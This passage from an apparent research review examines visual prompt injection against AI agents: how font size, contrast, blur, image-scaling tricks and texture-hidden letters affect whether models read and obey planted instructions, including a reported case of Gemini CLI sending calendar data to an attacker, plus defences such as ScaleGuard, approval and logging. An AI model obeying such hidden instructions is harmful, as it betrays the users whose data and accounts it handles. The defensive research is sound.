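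Harmful actions increased very little in percentage points, but they rose by nearly the same factor as reading. Reading rose by a factor of 1.8 for Gemini and 2.4 for GPT-4o, while harmful actions rose by factors of 1.7 and 2.2. This is what we would expect from the product if the later steps stay the same, but each set of 300 cases had only 5 to 12 harmful actions, so the close match may be luck.

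The developer largely controls the last factor, a. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with read-only access to a database, which a company can deploy far more widely than one that can also write to it. Permissions help less when the harmful action resembles the agent's normal work. An expense agent has to be able to enter amounts, so a planted sentence can lead it to enter the wrong amount without any extra permission.

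Human approval of consequential actions helps if it comes before they run. Claude can return several actions in one turn, enough to complete a multi-step task, so Anthropic advises developers who want this approval to ask for it before each consequential action.

The value of w depends on the model and its settings. GPT-6 Astra receives a 4K screen at native size by default, so it may read small text without zooming, and a zoom tool would then add little risk. Scaling attacks also contribute mainly to the first term, because their text tends to disappear when the agent crops the image at native resolution.

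### Whether zoom helps the defence

A zoom tool can also work against the attacker. A model that detects a suspicious line of grey text can enlarge it to check whether it is a refund policy or an instruction. The crop also leaves a record of which region the model enlarged and what it received.

There is some evidence that models can learn to inspect images for danger. In *Fine-Grained RLAIF for Visual Safety*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B harmless-sounding questions about pictures with easily overlooked hazards, such as a smudged label on a chemical bottle. An answer counted as correct if it named the hazard and explained the risk.

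The zoom tool alone was a weak defence, and most of the improvement came with training. Switching on the tool raised accuracy from 25% to 40% on home scenes, but only from 17.86% to 21.43% on industrial scenes, about two more pictures in a test set of roughly 60. The researchers then trained the model with rewards for cropping the hazard and explaining the danger, and accuracy reached 86.71% on industrial scenes and at least 91% in the other three areas.

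None of these hazards was an instruction to the model, so a bottle of acid was no more dangerous to the model after it read the label. A planted instruction can work only once the model reads it. If the model that inspects the text also has permission to act, inspecting the text exposes that model to the attack. The model also needs a reason to look, and it may not have one when the letters are 7 pixels tall in the corner of a receipt.

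A separate filter avoids both problems. It can inspect every crop whether or not the main model is suspicious, and a filter without tools can do little damage if the text misleads it. If the filter receives the same enlarged crop as the model and does not shrink it, zooming in makes the attacker's text easier for both to read. This is an inference from the geometry, but it is the most convincing argument for zoom as a defence.

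Comparing views can also expose scaling attacks. Text that appears in the whole view but not in a native-resolution crop is a warning sign, and Zhao and colleagues built a detector based on this kind of mismatch.

A record of the agent's zooms is useful only if someone keeps it. With Anthropic's tool, screenshots and actions stay in the developer's environment, and its guide recommends logging every action. The log has to include both the coordinates and the returned image. It also has to be stored outside the model's context, because developers often remove old screenshots from the context to save space. The model's own account can't replace the log, since the FlagEval researchers couldn't tell real crops from imagined ones. A good log can show which sentence the model could read just before it changed the amount on the expense form, but the company may have already paid the claim by the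 time anyone checks.

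## Experiments on the size and contrast of injected text

In the formula for harm, r is the chance that a model reads the injected text and o is the chance that it then obeys. Researchers have studied both by planting text of different sizes and shades in images and counting how often the attack works. In the attack experiments below, the model saw a fixed image and had no zoom tool. The attack success rate is then

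A = r × o.

The model has to read the injected text before it can follow it, so a success rate of 76% means that it read the text at least 76% of the time. A success rate of zero is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to make out the letters, or it may read every word and carry on with the user's request.

### Size

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, took 1,000 harmful requests from SALAD-Bench, a public collection for testing safety training. They drew each request as black text on a white image of 1024 × 1024 pixels, in twelve font sizes from 6 to 28 pixels, and told four models to follow the instructions in the image. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o, used as a judge, flagged anything in the answer that could help someone carry out the request.

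| Font size | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 pixels | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10 pixels | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 12 pixels | 7.0% | 18.8% | 75.5% | 42.7% |
| 20 pixels | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| 28 pixels | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |
| Typed as ordinary text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

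At 6 pixels, the success rate was close to zero for GPT-4o and Claude but not for the other two models. All four rates rose steeply up to about 10 pixels and then levelled off. Differences of a few percentage points above 10 pixels mean little, since the paper gives both 48.2% and 43.4% for Qwen at 20 pixels.

These attacks are closer to jailbreaks than to prompt injection, because the user asks the model to follow the instructions in the image. The effect of size is still informative, because the letters grow while the wording and the model stay the same. Size is not the only factor, since GPT-4o and Claude complied much more often with typed requests than with the same requests drawn in an image at any size.

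*Image-based Prompt Injection* gave GPT-4-turbo only a photograph, with no user request alongside the attacker's instruction. An attack succeeded if the model produced the attacker's chosen output instead of describing the picture. The researchers tried eight wordings in bright, easily visible text, with 800 attempts at each size. The success rate rose from 0% at a font scale of 0.10 to 1% at 0.15, 10% at 0.20, 27% at 0.25 and 38% at 0.30.

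The researchers put the threshold for reliable injection at a scale of about 0.3, but that was the largest size in the series, and the success rate was still rising. In a separate test, they started the text at a scale of 1.0 and shrank it only when it didn't fit. The same eight wordings then succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts. The series is better evidence for a lower limit, since the attack almost never worked below 0.20.

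In a harder test by Chen and colleagues, the user asked a real question about a scanned document, and the attack succeeded only if the model made the attacker's exact tool call. Across 100 tasks per model, injected text in an 8-pixel font succeeded 7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.7 and 5% against GPT-5.5. At the default size, which fits the whole injected sentence on one line, both rates were 47%.

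The two models differed between those extremes. The attack success rate for GPT-5.5 jumped from 13% at 10 pixels to 34% at 12, reached 43% at 16 and then changed little, a pattern much like that of the models in the table above. Claude's rate rose more slowly, to 24% at 16 pixels and 32% at 24. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the attacker's tool call in 76% of cases even at 8 pixels, and the attack's success rate showed no clear trend with text size.

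### Contrast and blur

An older experiment, in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (October 2025), shows how size and contrast interact. The open-weight model LLaVA-NeXT-72B had to pick the breed of a cat or dog from four options in each of 500 photographs, all resized to 672 × 672 pixels. The injected text told the model to give a particular wrong answer, and the attack succeeded if it did. A cap on how much any pixel could change kept the text faint. The table gives the success rates for a single copy of the text, with the cap expressed as a share of the full brightness range.

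| Font size | Cap of 3% | Cap of 6% | Cap of 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8% | 6.8% | 8.4% |
| 20 | 25.4% | 48.6% | 65.6% |
| 30 | 26.6% | 48.6% | 68.0% |
| 40 | 24.6% | 46.4% | 69.4% |
| 50 | 17.4% | 37.6% | 64.8% |

Without any attack, the model was wrong 9% of the time, so it would give each of the three wrong answers about 3% of the time by chance. Attacks with the smallest text succeeded only slightly more often than that, even with four times the contrast. The same increase in contrast helped much more with larger text, raising the success rate from 26.6% to 68.0% at size 30.

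Very large text did worse under the tightest contrast cap. Bigger letters need a bigger patch of even background, and when the researchers' program couldn't find one, the faint strokes got lost among the details of the photograph. An attacker can make large text easier to read by increasing its contrast, but then a person is more likely to notice it.

Slightly more contrast can make injected text much more likely to succeed. In one comparison in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, text in the average colour of its surroundings succeeded 18% of the time. Success rose to 52% and then 64% as the researchers made the text slightly brighter, although even the brightest version differed from the average colour by less than a tenth of the brightness range. Blending each pixel of the text into the photograph hid it better from people, but success never exceeded 10%. Nearly transparent overlays on phones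 also rely on models being able to read text that people don't notice.

Balakrishnan and colleagues found almost no effect when they halved the contrast of their 20-pixel text. Claude's rate fell from 18.0% to 14.9%, and the other three models' rates changed by less than two percentage points. But black text on white paper is still easy to read at half contrast, so this is a weak test of faint text. Adding random noise to the image also had almost no effect.

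Heavy blur reduced the attack success rate much more than moderate blur did, probably because it destroys the shapes of the letters. Heavy blur cut the rate from 18.0% to 0.7% for Claude and from 74.5% to 26.7% for Mistral. Moderate blur lowered it by only about three percentage points for Claude and one for Mistral.

Chen and colleagues tested much lower contrasts, varying the background behind the injected text from solid black to a shade that nearly matched the page. The attack's success rate against both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 fell from 47% at the highest contrast to 0% at the lowest. At a middle level, the rate was already 0% for Claude, while GPT-5.5 still made the attacker's tool call 13% of the time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate stayed between 77% and 85% at all contrast levels.

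Gemini's result shows that the words were still readable at the lowest contrast, at least in the version of the image Gemini received. Claude and GPT-5.5 may have missed them, or seen them and treated them as part of the document. Chen and colleagues did not ask the models to read the text back, so we can't tell from their figures which happened.

They also halved the resolution of each image and then enlarged it to its original size, so the letters kept their height but lost detail. The attack success rate fell from 47% to 4% on GPT-5.5, to 25% on Claude and to 57% on Gemini. The loss of detail alone was therefore enough to stop most of the attacks that had worked on GPT-5.5. The researchers had prepared the injected text for unprocessed images, and an attack adapted to this processing might do better.

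### Failure to read and failure to obey

Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, looked at why attacks fail. They picked 50 harmful requests that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had both answered when they were typed but not when they were shown in a degraded image. They sorted the failures by whether the model reported that it couldn't read the text, refused, or did something else. With 6-pixel text, GPT-4o reported that it couldn't read 35 of the 50 requests and refused 10.

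The researchers next altered the pixels slightly to make the image more similar to its text, as measured by four other models. GPT-4o then failed to read only 10 requests, but it refused 28, and one attack succeeded. The change made more requests legible to GPT-4o, but it refused most of these. The same change raised the attack success rate on Mistral, which refuses less often, from 44% to 58%.

This shows that a model won't necessarily follow text just because it can read it, but the result doesn't apply directly to the receipt. GPT-4o was refusing openly harmful requests, whereas the sentence planted on the receipt may look harmless.

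In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied commands of that harmless-looking kind. They turned documents into page images, planted a command in each, and asked models questions about the documents. In the system prompt, they told the models not to trust the documents. An attack succeeded if the model carried out the command, for example by adding a marker after its answer. In separate runs, they asked the models to copy the command word for word without obeying it.

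All three models could read many commands that they didn't follow. Across 90 documents, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite copied out 91% of the commands to add a marker and carried out 38%. Qwen3-VL-8B copied out 67% and GPT-5-nano 52%, but neither carried out any. The type of command also mattered, since Qwen obeyed 77% of the time when told to replace its whole answer with a fixed phrase.

Liu and colleagues then had the user either permit or forbid the command, without changing the pages. Gemini carried out 100% of the commands to add a marker or reformat the answer when the user permitted them, but few when the user forbade them. Poor legibility therefore can't explain Gemini's failures to obey. Even with permission, GPT-5-nano obeyed commands in images far less often than typed ones, so it may have had real trouble with the images.

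Copying tests can mislead in the other direction, since a model that fails to copy out a command may be following it. When the documents were ordinary text, Qwen copied out only one of the 90 commands to replace the answer, because it obeyed the other 89.

Older and simpler checks also show models reading text without obeying it. In a preliminary test with a photograph of a tiger, *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* found that every model, including one with only 3 billion parameters, could read back the text on the picture, but only the largest models followed it. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested whether models could read the overlaid instructions before testing whether they obeyed them, and most of the models detected more than 80% of the instructions.

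A model can also fail to use text that it can read. *VLMs Read Aloud* (Shi, 2026, not the Shi who led the symbol tests) tested models on questions about passages shown as images, with no injected instructions. When the letters were 15 pixels tall, Qwen3-VL-8B could transcribe the evidence for 84% of the questions. On those questions, its accuracy was still 10.7 points lower when it answered from the image than from its own transcript. At 24 pixels, the gap shrank to 3.8 points.

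If injected instructions behave like evidence, text may need to be larger to influence a model than to be legible. That would help explain why Claude's success rate in Chen and colleagues' test kept rising as the text grew well past the smallest size that models can usually read. Nobody has tested this with injected text.

| Study | What the user asked for | What counted as success | Did it measure reading separately? |
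|---|---|---|---|
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Follow the image | Any help with a harmful request | No |
| Balakrishnan and Mendapara | Follow the image | Any help with a harmful request | Partly, by sorting the failures in 50 chosen cases |
| *Image-based Prompt Injection* | Nothing | The attacker's chosen output | No |
| *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* | Name the breed | The attacker's wrong answer | Only in the tiger test |
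| Chen and colleagues | Answer a question about a document | The attacker's exact tool call | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Answer a question about a document | Carrying out the planted command | Yes, for three models |

### Why pixel thresholds don't compare

These results give text height in pixels of the original image, but the model may receive a smaller version, so they don't establish that injected text stops working below 8 or 10 pixels. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, measured how much this resizing matters. They printed random five-character codes on plain grey images of four sizes and found the height of capital letters at which each model read half the codes correctly.

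| Model and setting | Image 1,024 pixels wide | 4,096 pixels wide | 8,000 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 pixels | 6.5 pixels | 12.0 pixels |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, "high" (same as default) | 4.2 pixels | 7.5 pixels | 13.2 pixels |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, "low" | 4.4 pixels | 13.2 pixels | 26.7 pixels |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" | 4.2 pixels | 8.5 pixels | 15.7 pixels |

The same Gemini model has a threshold of 4 or 27 pixels, depending on the image size and one setting. Converting the thresholds to the pixels the model receives removes much of the disagreement. Anthropic's limits shrink the 8,000-pixel image to 2,212 pixels, which reduces Claude's 12-pixel letters to about 3.3 pixels. The same calculation gives 3.5 pixels for the middle column, and the smallest image is not shrunk.

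The receipt's letters are 7 pixels tall in the whole view, well above that limit, so a current Claude model might read the fine print without zooming if it looks there. Vohra and Xu drew a red ring around each code, which made it easy to see where to look.

The conversion requires the image's dimensions, which the attack studies don't always give. Balakrishnan and colleagues report using 1024 × 1024 images, which take up 1,369 tokens under Anthropic's rule. That is within even the older limit, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 should have received them at full size. Chen and colleagues give font sizes in pixels but not the dimensions of the scanned documents, so their 8-pixel text may have reached the models at 8 pixels or at 4. *Image-based Prompt Injection* gives only a relative font scale.

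Researchers also measure letter size in different ways. Font size describes the height of the whole line of type, and in common plain fonts a capital letter is only about 70% of that height. The 6-pixel font in *Reading Between the Pixels* therefore has capitals about 4 pixels tall, which is at the limit Vohra and Xu found for newer models. Measuring letters in tokens per side accounts for shrinking, but not for blur, contrast or differences between models.

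The smallest text a model can read also depends on the kind of image. On the clean, computer-drawn letter charts in *Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026), most models kept at least 90% accuracy down to letters about 5 pixels tall, but GPT-4o did so only down to 7.2 pixels. On real video frames of packaging and other household objects, accuracy began to fall at about 20 pixels. A threshold measured on clean black text is therefore a reasonable guide for a screenshot but too low for a phone photograph of a crumpled receipt.

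### What a crop could change

Suppose an attacker writes in capitals 8 pixels tall on a 4K screen. With the limits in Anthropic's sample code, the capitals shrink to about 3 pixels in the view of the whole screen, just below the size at which Claude Sonnet 5.5 read half the codes. A crop 800 pixels wide enlarges them to about 14 pixels, the height of capitals in a 20-pixel font. All four models in *Reading Between the Pixels* had reached their plateau by that font size.

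By the same calculation, cropping matters most for capitals shorter than about 9 to 11 pixels on the original screen. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could probably read larger capitals in the whole view if they were sharp and dark. The limit would be higher for faint text and for models with weaker vision.

Two of the experiments come close to testing this. Shi enlarged blurry 6-pixel text without adding detail, much as a tool does when it crops a shrunken copy. On questions it could answer from ordinary text, Qwen3-VL-8B recognised 49% of the evidence when the letters were 9 pixels tall and 86% when they were 15 pixels tall. Liu and colleagues exported the same pages at a higher resolution, 1,280 pixels wide instead of 704. The rate at which Qwen carried out the command to replace its answer rose by over 25 percentage points.

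In both cases, the researchers enlarged the image before the model saw it. Shi and Vohra and Xu also ran tests in which the model chose what to enlarge, but their images contained no injected instructions. In the experiments with injected text, the model could not zoom. We can therefore only infer that a crop can enlarge such text past the same size thresholds, and that the model might then obey it.

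## Experiments on text that appears only when an image is shrunk

In a scaling attack, text appears when software shrinks an image, instead of disappearing as fine print does. Researchers have built such images in two ways. The first exploits shrinking methods that ignore most of an image's pixels, and better software can stop it. The second hides large letters, made of broad light and dark patches, under a busy texture. Shrinking removes the texture and leaves the letters, so changing the shrinking method doesn't help.

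### Pixels that shrinking ignores

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, introduced scaling attacks, which use images that turn into different pictures when software shrinks them. The attacks worked on image classifiers, web browsers and cloud image services from companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. The cloud services did not reveal how they shrank images or to what size.

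Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, explained the cause. Shrinking software computes each pixel of the small image as a weighted average over a window of the original. Some methods keep the window the same width however much they shrink the image, so gaps open between the windows, and the pixels in the gaps have no effect on the result. If software shrinks each side by a factor of β and the window is σ pixels wide, the share of original pixels that count is

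r ≤ (σ / β)².

An attacker can control the small image by changing only those pixels in the large one. The table applies the formula to a 4K screen under the limits in Anthropic's sample code, and to an image shrunk eightfold. It uses the window widths that Quiring and colleagues found in OpenCV and TensorFlow, two widely used software libraries.

| Shrinking method | Window width (σ) | Pixels that count, 4K screen (β = 2.7) | Pixels that count, eightfold (β = 8) |
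|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | at most 14% | at most 1.6% |
| Bilinear | 2 | at most 55% | at most 6% |
| Bicubic | 4 | up to 100% | at most 25% |
| Area averaging | β | 100% | 100% |

Someone who supplies an image file can raise β by making the image larger, but someone who controls only a picture on a web page can't, because the display and the application determine how much the screenshot shrinks.

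Quiring and colleagues asked 36 people to name what they saw in images built to fool a classifier. They missed most attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow when β was above 5. They always spotted attacks on Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, which use wider windows as β grows. Area averaging gives every pixel equal weight, and attacks designed to beat it had to overwrite so much of the original image that the hidden picture was visible in every case.

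Developers who shrink their own screenshots can therefore block this kind of attack by using area averaging, though Anthropic's guidance allows any convenient method.

Software can also detect these attacks, because the altered pixels are evenly spaced and leave regular peaks in the image's frequency spectrum. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reports catching at least 99% of attacks that replaced the whole picture. When the attack changed only a small area, as an injected sentence might, the frequency test caught 90%. It failed against attackers who knew about it, but tests that examined the pixels directly still worked.

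### From classifiers to AI products

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, an August 2025 report by the security company Trail of Bits, describes scaling attacks that carry instructions. In the main demonstration, a user gives a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. When software shrinks the picture, an instruction appears, but the user never sees the shrunken version. Gemini follows the instruction and uses Zapier, a service that connects to other applications, to send the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address.

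The data theft depended on automatic approval. The researchers used Zapier's default configuration, which marked the connection as trusted, so Gemini CLI ran every Zapier call without asking the user. According to a news summary from AllMind AI, Google replied that the risk arises only when a user turns off safeguards, not from a flaw in Gemini CLI's default settings.

Trail of Bits also got scaling attacks to work on Gemini's web interface and API, Google's Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's AI product. Vertex AI Studio displayed the original picture to the user while the model received the shrunken one. The report shows that these attacks are possible but gives no success rates, and none of the demonstrations involved a crop tool.

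An attack image has to match the target's shrinking method, so the researchers first identified each system's method by sending it test patterns. They also released Anamorpher, an open-source program for making and viewing these images.

They prefer limiting the size of uploads to shrinking images. Where software has to shrink images, they want it to show the user exactly what the model receives. They consider the strongest defence to be requiring the user's explicit approval before text in an image can start a sensitive tool call. A preview is less useful for an agent that takes dozens of screenshots while nobody is watching, but requiring approval still works there.

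*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) automated the search for such images by adjusting an image after each reply from Gemini 2.5 Flash. It reports success rates of 87% and 91% for two search methods, although its abstract gives 84.5%. The test used only 20 images, and the paper gives identical figures for how often the model produced an unintended answer or classification. The search also started from random noise instead of text. The results therefore suggest that the model can be misled, but they are weak evidence that it read and followed a hidden instruction.

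### Large letters under a texture

In the main experiment of *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift*, Zhao and colleagues used an image generator to work short commands into busy scenes, such as woven baskets and snowy forests. They combined 30 commands with 10 scenes to get 300 images of 512 × 512 pixels. They then asked four models to describe each image and any text in it, once at full size and once after shrinking. An attack succeeded if the model

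- did not report the command at 512 pixels, and
- did report it in the shrunken copy.

This success rate measures reading, and the models did not have to obey anything.

| Model | Shrunk to 64 pixels | Shrunk to 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.33% | 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.67% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 62.67% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.33% | 7.0% |
| Average | 58.75% | 17.68% |

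The average fell further, to 6.85% at 224 pixels and 5.60% at 336. The full-size condition did not change, so the models read fewer commands as the shrunken copy got larger.

The attacker needed no access to the target models. The researchers used another model, Qwen2.5-VL, to pick training images for the generator, and finalized the 300 test images before showing them to any of the four targets. An existing generator without this training averaged 41.08% success. Retraining the generator on its own successes helped for three rounds, but a fourth round lowered success against every model.

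Most agents shrink a screen by much less than a factor of eight. Under the limits in Anthropic's sample code, a 4K screen shrinks by a factor of 2.7. The nearest factors in the experiment were 2.3 (the 224-pixel copies) and 4 (the 128-pixel copies), so the average success rate at 2.7 might be between 7% and 18%. This is a rough inference, and an attacker might do better with images designed for that factor. An uploaded image would have to be more than 12,500 pixels long to shrink eightfold under a limit of 1,568 pixels.

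In the web-agent test described earlier, the same images made agents report the hidden command far more often, while the rate of harmful actions stayed near 4%. That test provides little evidence about shrinking, because the web page showed each picture at its full width of 512 pixels in a window 1,920 pixels wide. Even if the agent's software had shrunk the window to 1,280 pixels, the picture would have been about 341 pixels wide, close to the size at which the average success rate was 5.60%.

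The task also told the agents to look for hidden text, which probably explains much of why they read it. An agent with an ordinary task, such as filing a receipt, would have less reason to look. The harmful actions were mainly using one of ten page elements that the attacker controlled, or typing text that served the attacker.

### Comparing large and small views

Zhao and colleagues tested five general-purpose filters against their attack, using 100 images and the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The attack succeeded 68% of the time without a filter and 67% to 69% with area averaging, a median filter, JPEG compression, blurring or random masking.

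These results are compatible with those of Quiring and colleagues, who stopped every attack they tested with a type of median filter and recommended area averaging. Those defences remove the influence of a few altered pixels, but the letters in the newer images don't depend on a few pixels. Averaging preserves broad patches of light and dark and smooths away the texture that hides them. Trail of Bits was therefore right to warn against relying on a safer shrinking method, even though such a method stops the older kind of attack.

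The researchers' own defence, ScaleGuard, checks for differences between large and small versions of an image, which detectors that use only one resolution miss. A model reads the image at 512 pixels and in nine smaller copies, made at three sizes with three shrinking methods. ScaleGuard rejects the image if text that is absent from the large version appears consistently in the small ones.

| | Attacks tested | Success without ScaleGuard | Success with ScaleGuard | Harmless images rejected |
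|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 70 | 61.4% | 24.3% | 0 of 70 |
| Attack after one round of adaptation | 40 | 42.5% | 15.0% | 0 of 40 |

ScaleGuard rejected 28 of the 70 original attacks, and 26 of those would otherwise have succeeded. For the second test, the researchers retrained the image generator on eight images that had got past ScaleGuard. ScaleGuard then rejected 27.5% of the attacks instead of 40%, but the new images also worked less often without any defence.

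One round with eight images is a mild adaptive attack, and a patient attacker could keep trying. The success rates also depend on how strictly the judge counts. In the main test, partly recovering the command counted as success. When the researchers required an exact match, ScaleGuard cut success from 15.7% to 5.7% for the original attack and from 17.5% to 7.5% for the adapted one. The numbers for the adapted attack were too small for a clear result.

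ScaleGuard raised no false alarms on 70 harmless images, which is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%. That would be a nuisance for an agent that processes hundreds of screenshots a day. The number of readings is another obstacle, since checking one screenshot and ten crops would take 110. ScaleGuard would also miss the fine print on the receipt, because that text appears in the large view and disappears from the small ones.

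### Models often miss text that people can read from a distance

Models can miss letters hidden under a texture even when a person can see them by squinting or stepping back. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) tested 11 models on 112 generated images that contained hidden words or objects. At full size, the models identified between 0% and 5.36% of the hidden words or objects. Telling the models to zoom in or out made almost no difference, but they had no tool for doing so. Shrinking the images to between 32 and 128 pixels raised every model's accuracy to at least 91%.

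Later results suggest that shrinking an image helps models read hidden words less than Li and colleagues found. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, retested the 56 hidden-word images with newer models. The four large models recognised 1.8% to 5.4% of the words at full size and 12.5% to 33.9% at one-eighth of that size. Two people who were allowed to squint found only 35.7% on average. Li and colleagues' scores may be higher because they followed a failed question with one that named the hidden word.

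Peng and colleagues also collected 1,076 images, most of them profile photos, from a real content-moderation system. People had hidden web addresses, contact details and slogans in the images, and the moderation model had reported no text. The researchers call this hidden text "squint text". The table shows how closely each model's transcription matched the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Six people scored 98.6.

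| Image the model received | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.26 | 18.15 | 8.33 | 24.44 |
| One-eighth size | 22.41 | 27.90 | 8.13 | 34.37 |
| 40 × 40 pixels | 11.07 | 44.91 | 6.26 | 66.88 |

Shrinking the images helped Gemini and Qwen a great deal, but it didn't help GPT-6 Astra, and it made Claude worse at the smallest size. Scores were low partly because nearly all the images mix Chinese characters with Latin letters. On the original images, Claude scored 33.48 for the Latin letters and 14.28 for the Chinese characters. The correct transcriptions also include ordinary visible text, so a model could score some points without reading any of the hidden text.

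The texture seems to be the main obstacle. When Peng and colleagues blurred the images without changing the number of visual tokens, the score of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, rose by 5 to 14 points. With the number of tokens fixed at 64, removing fine detail raised its score from 29.2 to 67.0. A standard contrast-enhancement method lowered the score slightly. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VACoT*, likewise found that brightness, contrast and sharpening tools had a negligible effect on their model's visual perception, and removed them. A few lines of Python that might make faint grey print legible would therefore probably do little for letters under a texture.

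Models can learn to read squint text without shrinking the image. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the original images, using as its teacher a second copy of the model that saw the shrunken image and the correct answer. The trained model's score on the original images rose from 26.50 to 88.61, with small losses on ordinary documents. A moderation model trained this way could catch much more hidden text, but an agent trained this way would also read instructions that it currently misses.

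### What a crop does to each kind of hidden text

None of the attack experiments in this section gave the model a crop tool, so the table is inferred from how the images work.

| Hidden text | Shrunken whole view | Enlarged crop of the original | Enlarged crop of the shrunken copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine print | Often unreadable | Readable | Larger but still blurred |
| Text made with a few altered pixels | Readable | Absent | Readable |
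| Large letters under a texture | Sometimes readable, if the image shrinks enough | Still hidden | As readable as in the shrunken view, if the letters fit in the crop |

The third column assumes that the tool enlarges the region, but it may have to shrink a large one. If the region is w pixels wide and the tool returns an image w′ pixels wide, the crop's own shrinking factor is

β′ = w / w′.

At an output width of 1,429 pixels, a region 2,858 pixels wide has a β′ of 2. β′ can be much higher when agents inspect very large photographs. A region covering half the width of a 12,000-pixel-wide photograph has a β′ of 4.2, which is higher than the β′ of the whole 4K screen.

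An instruction made for the whole view would rarely survive this second resizing. The attacker places altered pixels β apart, where the software will sample them. A crop that starts at position x₀ instead samples the image around the points

x₀, x₀ + β′, x₀ + 2β′, and so on.

When a region narrower than the whole image is returned at the same width, its β′ is smaller than β, so its sampling points soon drift away from the altered pixels.

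An attacker could instead design the text for the crop, so that the whole view and the full-size original look harmless and the instruction appears only after the model zooms in. The attacker would have to predict the crop's position and size quite precisely, and the cropped region would have to be large enough for the software to shrink it. With bilinear resizing and an output width of 1,429 pixels, the region would have to be more than 2,858 pixels wide before the software ignored any pixels. Most crops of a screen are too small for this, but a crop of a huge photograph could be large enough. No one has published a test of such an attack.

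After the tool resizes a crop, the model's own software may resize it again, shrinking it if it exceeds the model's limits or enlarging it if it is too small. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, software enlarged the 40 × 40 images to about 256 × 256 pixels before the model received them. Enlarging doesn't restore the lost texture, so some models could still read the letters. Checks and logs need to use the image after the final resizing, because an earlier version may differ from the one the model received.

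Zooming in doesn't help a model read letters hidden under a texture, because they appear only when the image is shrunk. A letter 5 pixels tall in a 64-pixel copy is 40 pixels tall in the 512-pixel original. Enlarging that part of the original by a factor of 1.8 makes the letter 72 pixels tall, or about 2.6 tokens per side for a Claude model. That would be enough for ordinary print, but the texture grows by the same factor and still covers the letter. Tokens per side is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can read this kind of text.

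A tool that shrinks images is more useful here. Xu and colleagues tested their small model, also called VACoT, with its tools switched on. It could crop, enlarge, shrink, rotate, flip and denoise an image, or trace its edges, and it received each result as a new image. It recognised 74.1% of the hidden words in the SemVink images, compared with 4.5% for the model it was built from. The small version of Thyme, a model that inspects images by writing and running code, recognised 1.8%, and a larger version recognised 0.9%.

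The researchers had also trained VACoT on other images with hidden text, so tools alone don't explain that difference. The hidden words weren't instructions, so the test doesn't show whether the model would obey hidden instructions. Still, the result suggests that an agent that can run its own image-processing code, as Gemini can, might uncover an instruction by shrinking a picture that looked harmless at full size and in every crop.

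## Experiments with the crop tool switched on and off

Experiments that run the same task with and without a crop tool mostly use ordinary questions, not attacks. They still show how often a model gets a small detail into a crop (c in the formula for harm) and how well it uses what the crop contains (r).

### Real crops and black ones

*VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 questions about crowded pictures such as street views, bookcases, maps and dense documents. For 99% of the questions, the detail that gives the answer covers no more than 1% of the picture. Nine models tried the questions with only the whole picture, and then with a tool that returned high-resolution crops. In a further condition, the models still chose when and where to zoom, but the tool returned a black image the same size as the crop. The table gives the share of correct answers for six of the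 models.

| Model | Question only, no picture | Whole view, no tool | Black crops | Real crops | Average number of real crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.67% | 16.33% | 12.00% | 56.00% | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.67% | 15.11% | 13.33% | 48.00% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.33% | 14.33% | 8.33% | 31.22% | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00% | 10.56% | 7.00% | 28.44% | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 4.00% | 15.00% | 6.67% | 22.11% | 3.5 |
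| Qwen3-VL-235B | 5.67% | 8.33% | 7.67% | 11.44% | 1.6 |

All nine models did better with real crops than with black ones, by 4 to 44 percentage points. But eight of the nine did worse with black crops than with the whole view alone, perhaps because the useless images distracted them. Giving GPT-5.4 a crop tool therefore improved its result by about 17 points (from 14.33% to 31.22%), less than the 23-point difference between real and black crops.

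The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro four other kinds of false crop to check whether the drop was limited to black images.

| What the tool returned | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The region the model asked for | 31.22% | 56.00% |
| That region, blurred | 11.33% | 14.00% |
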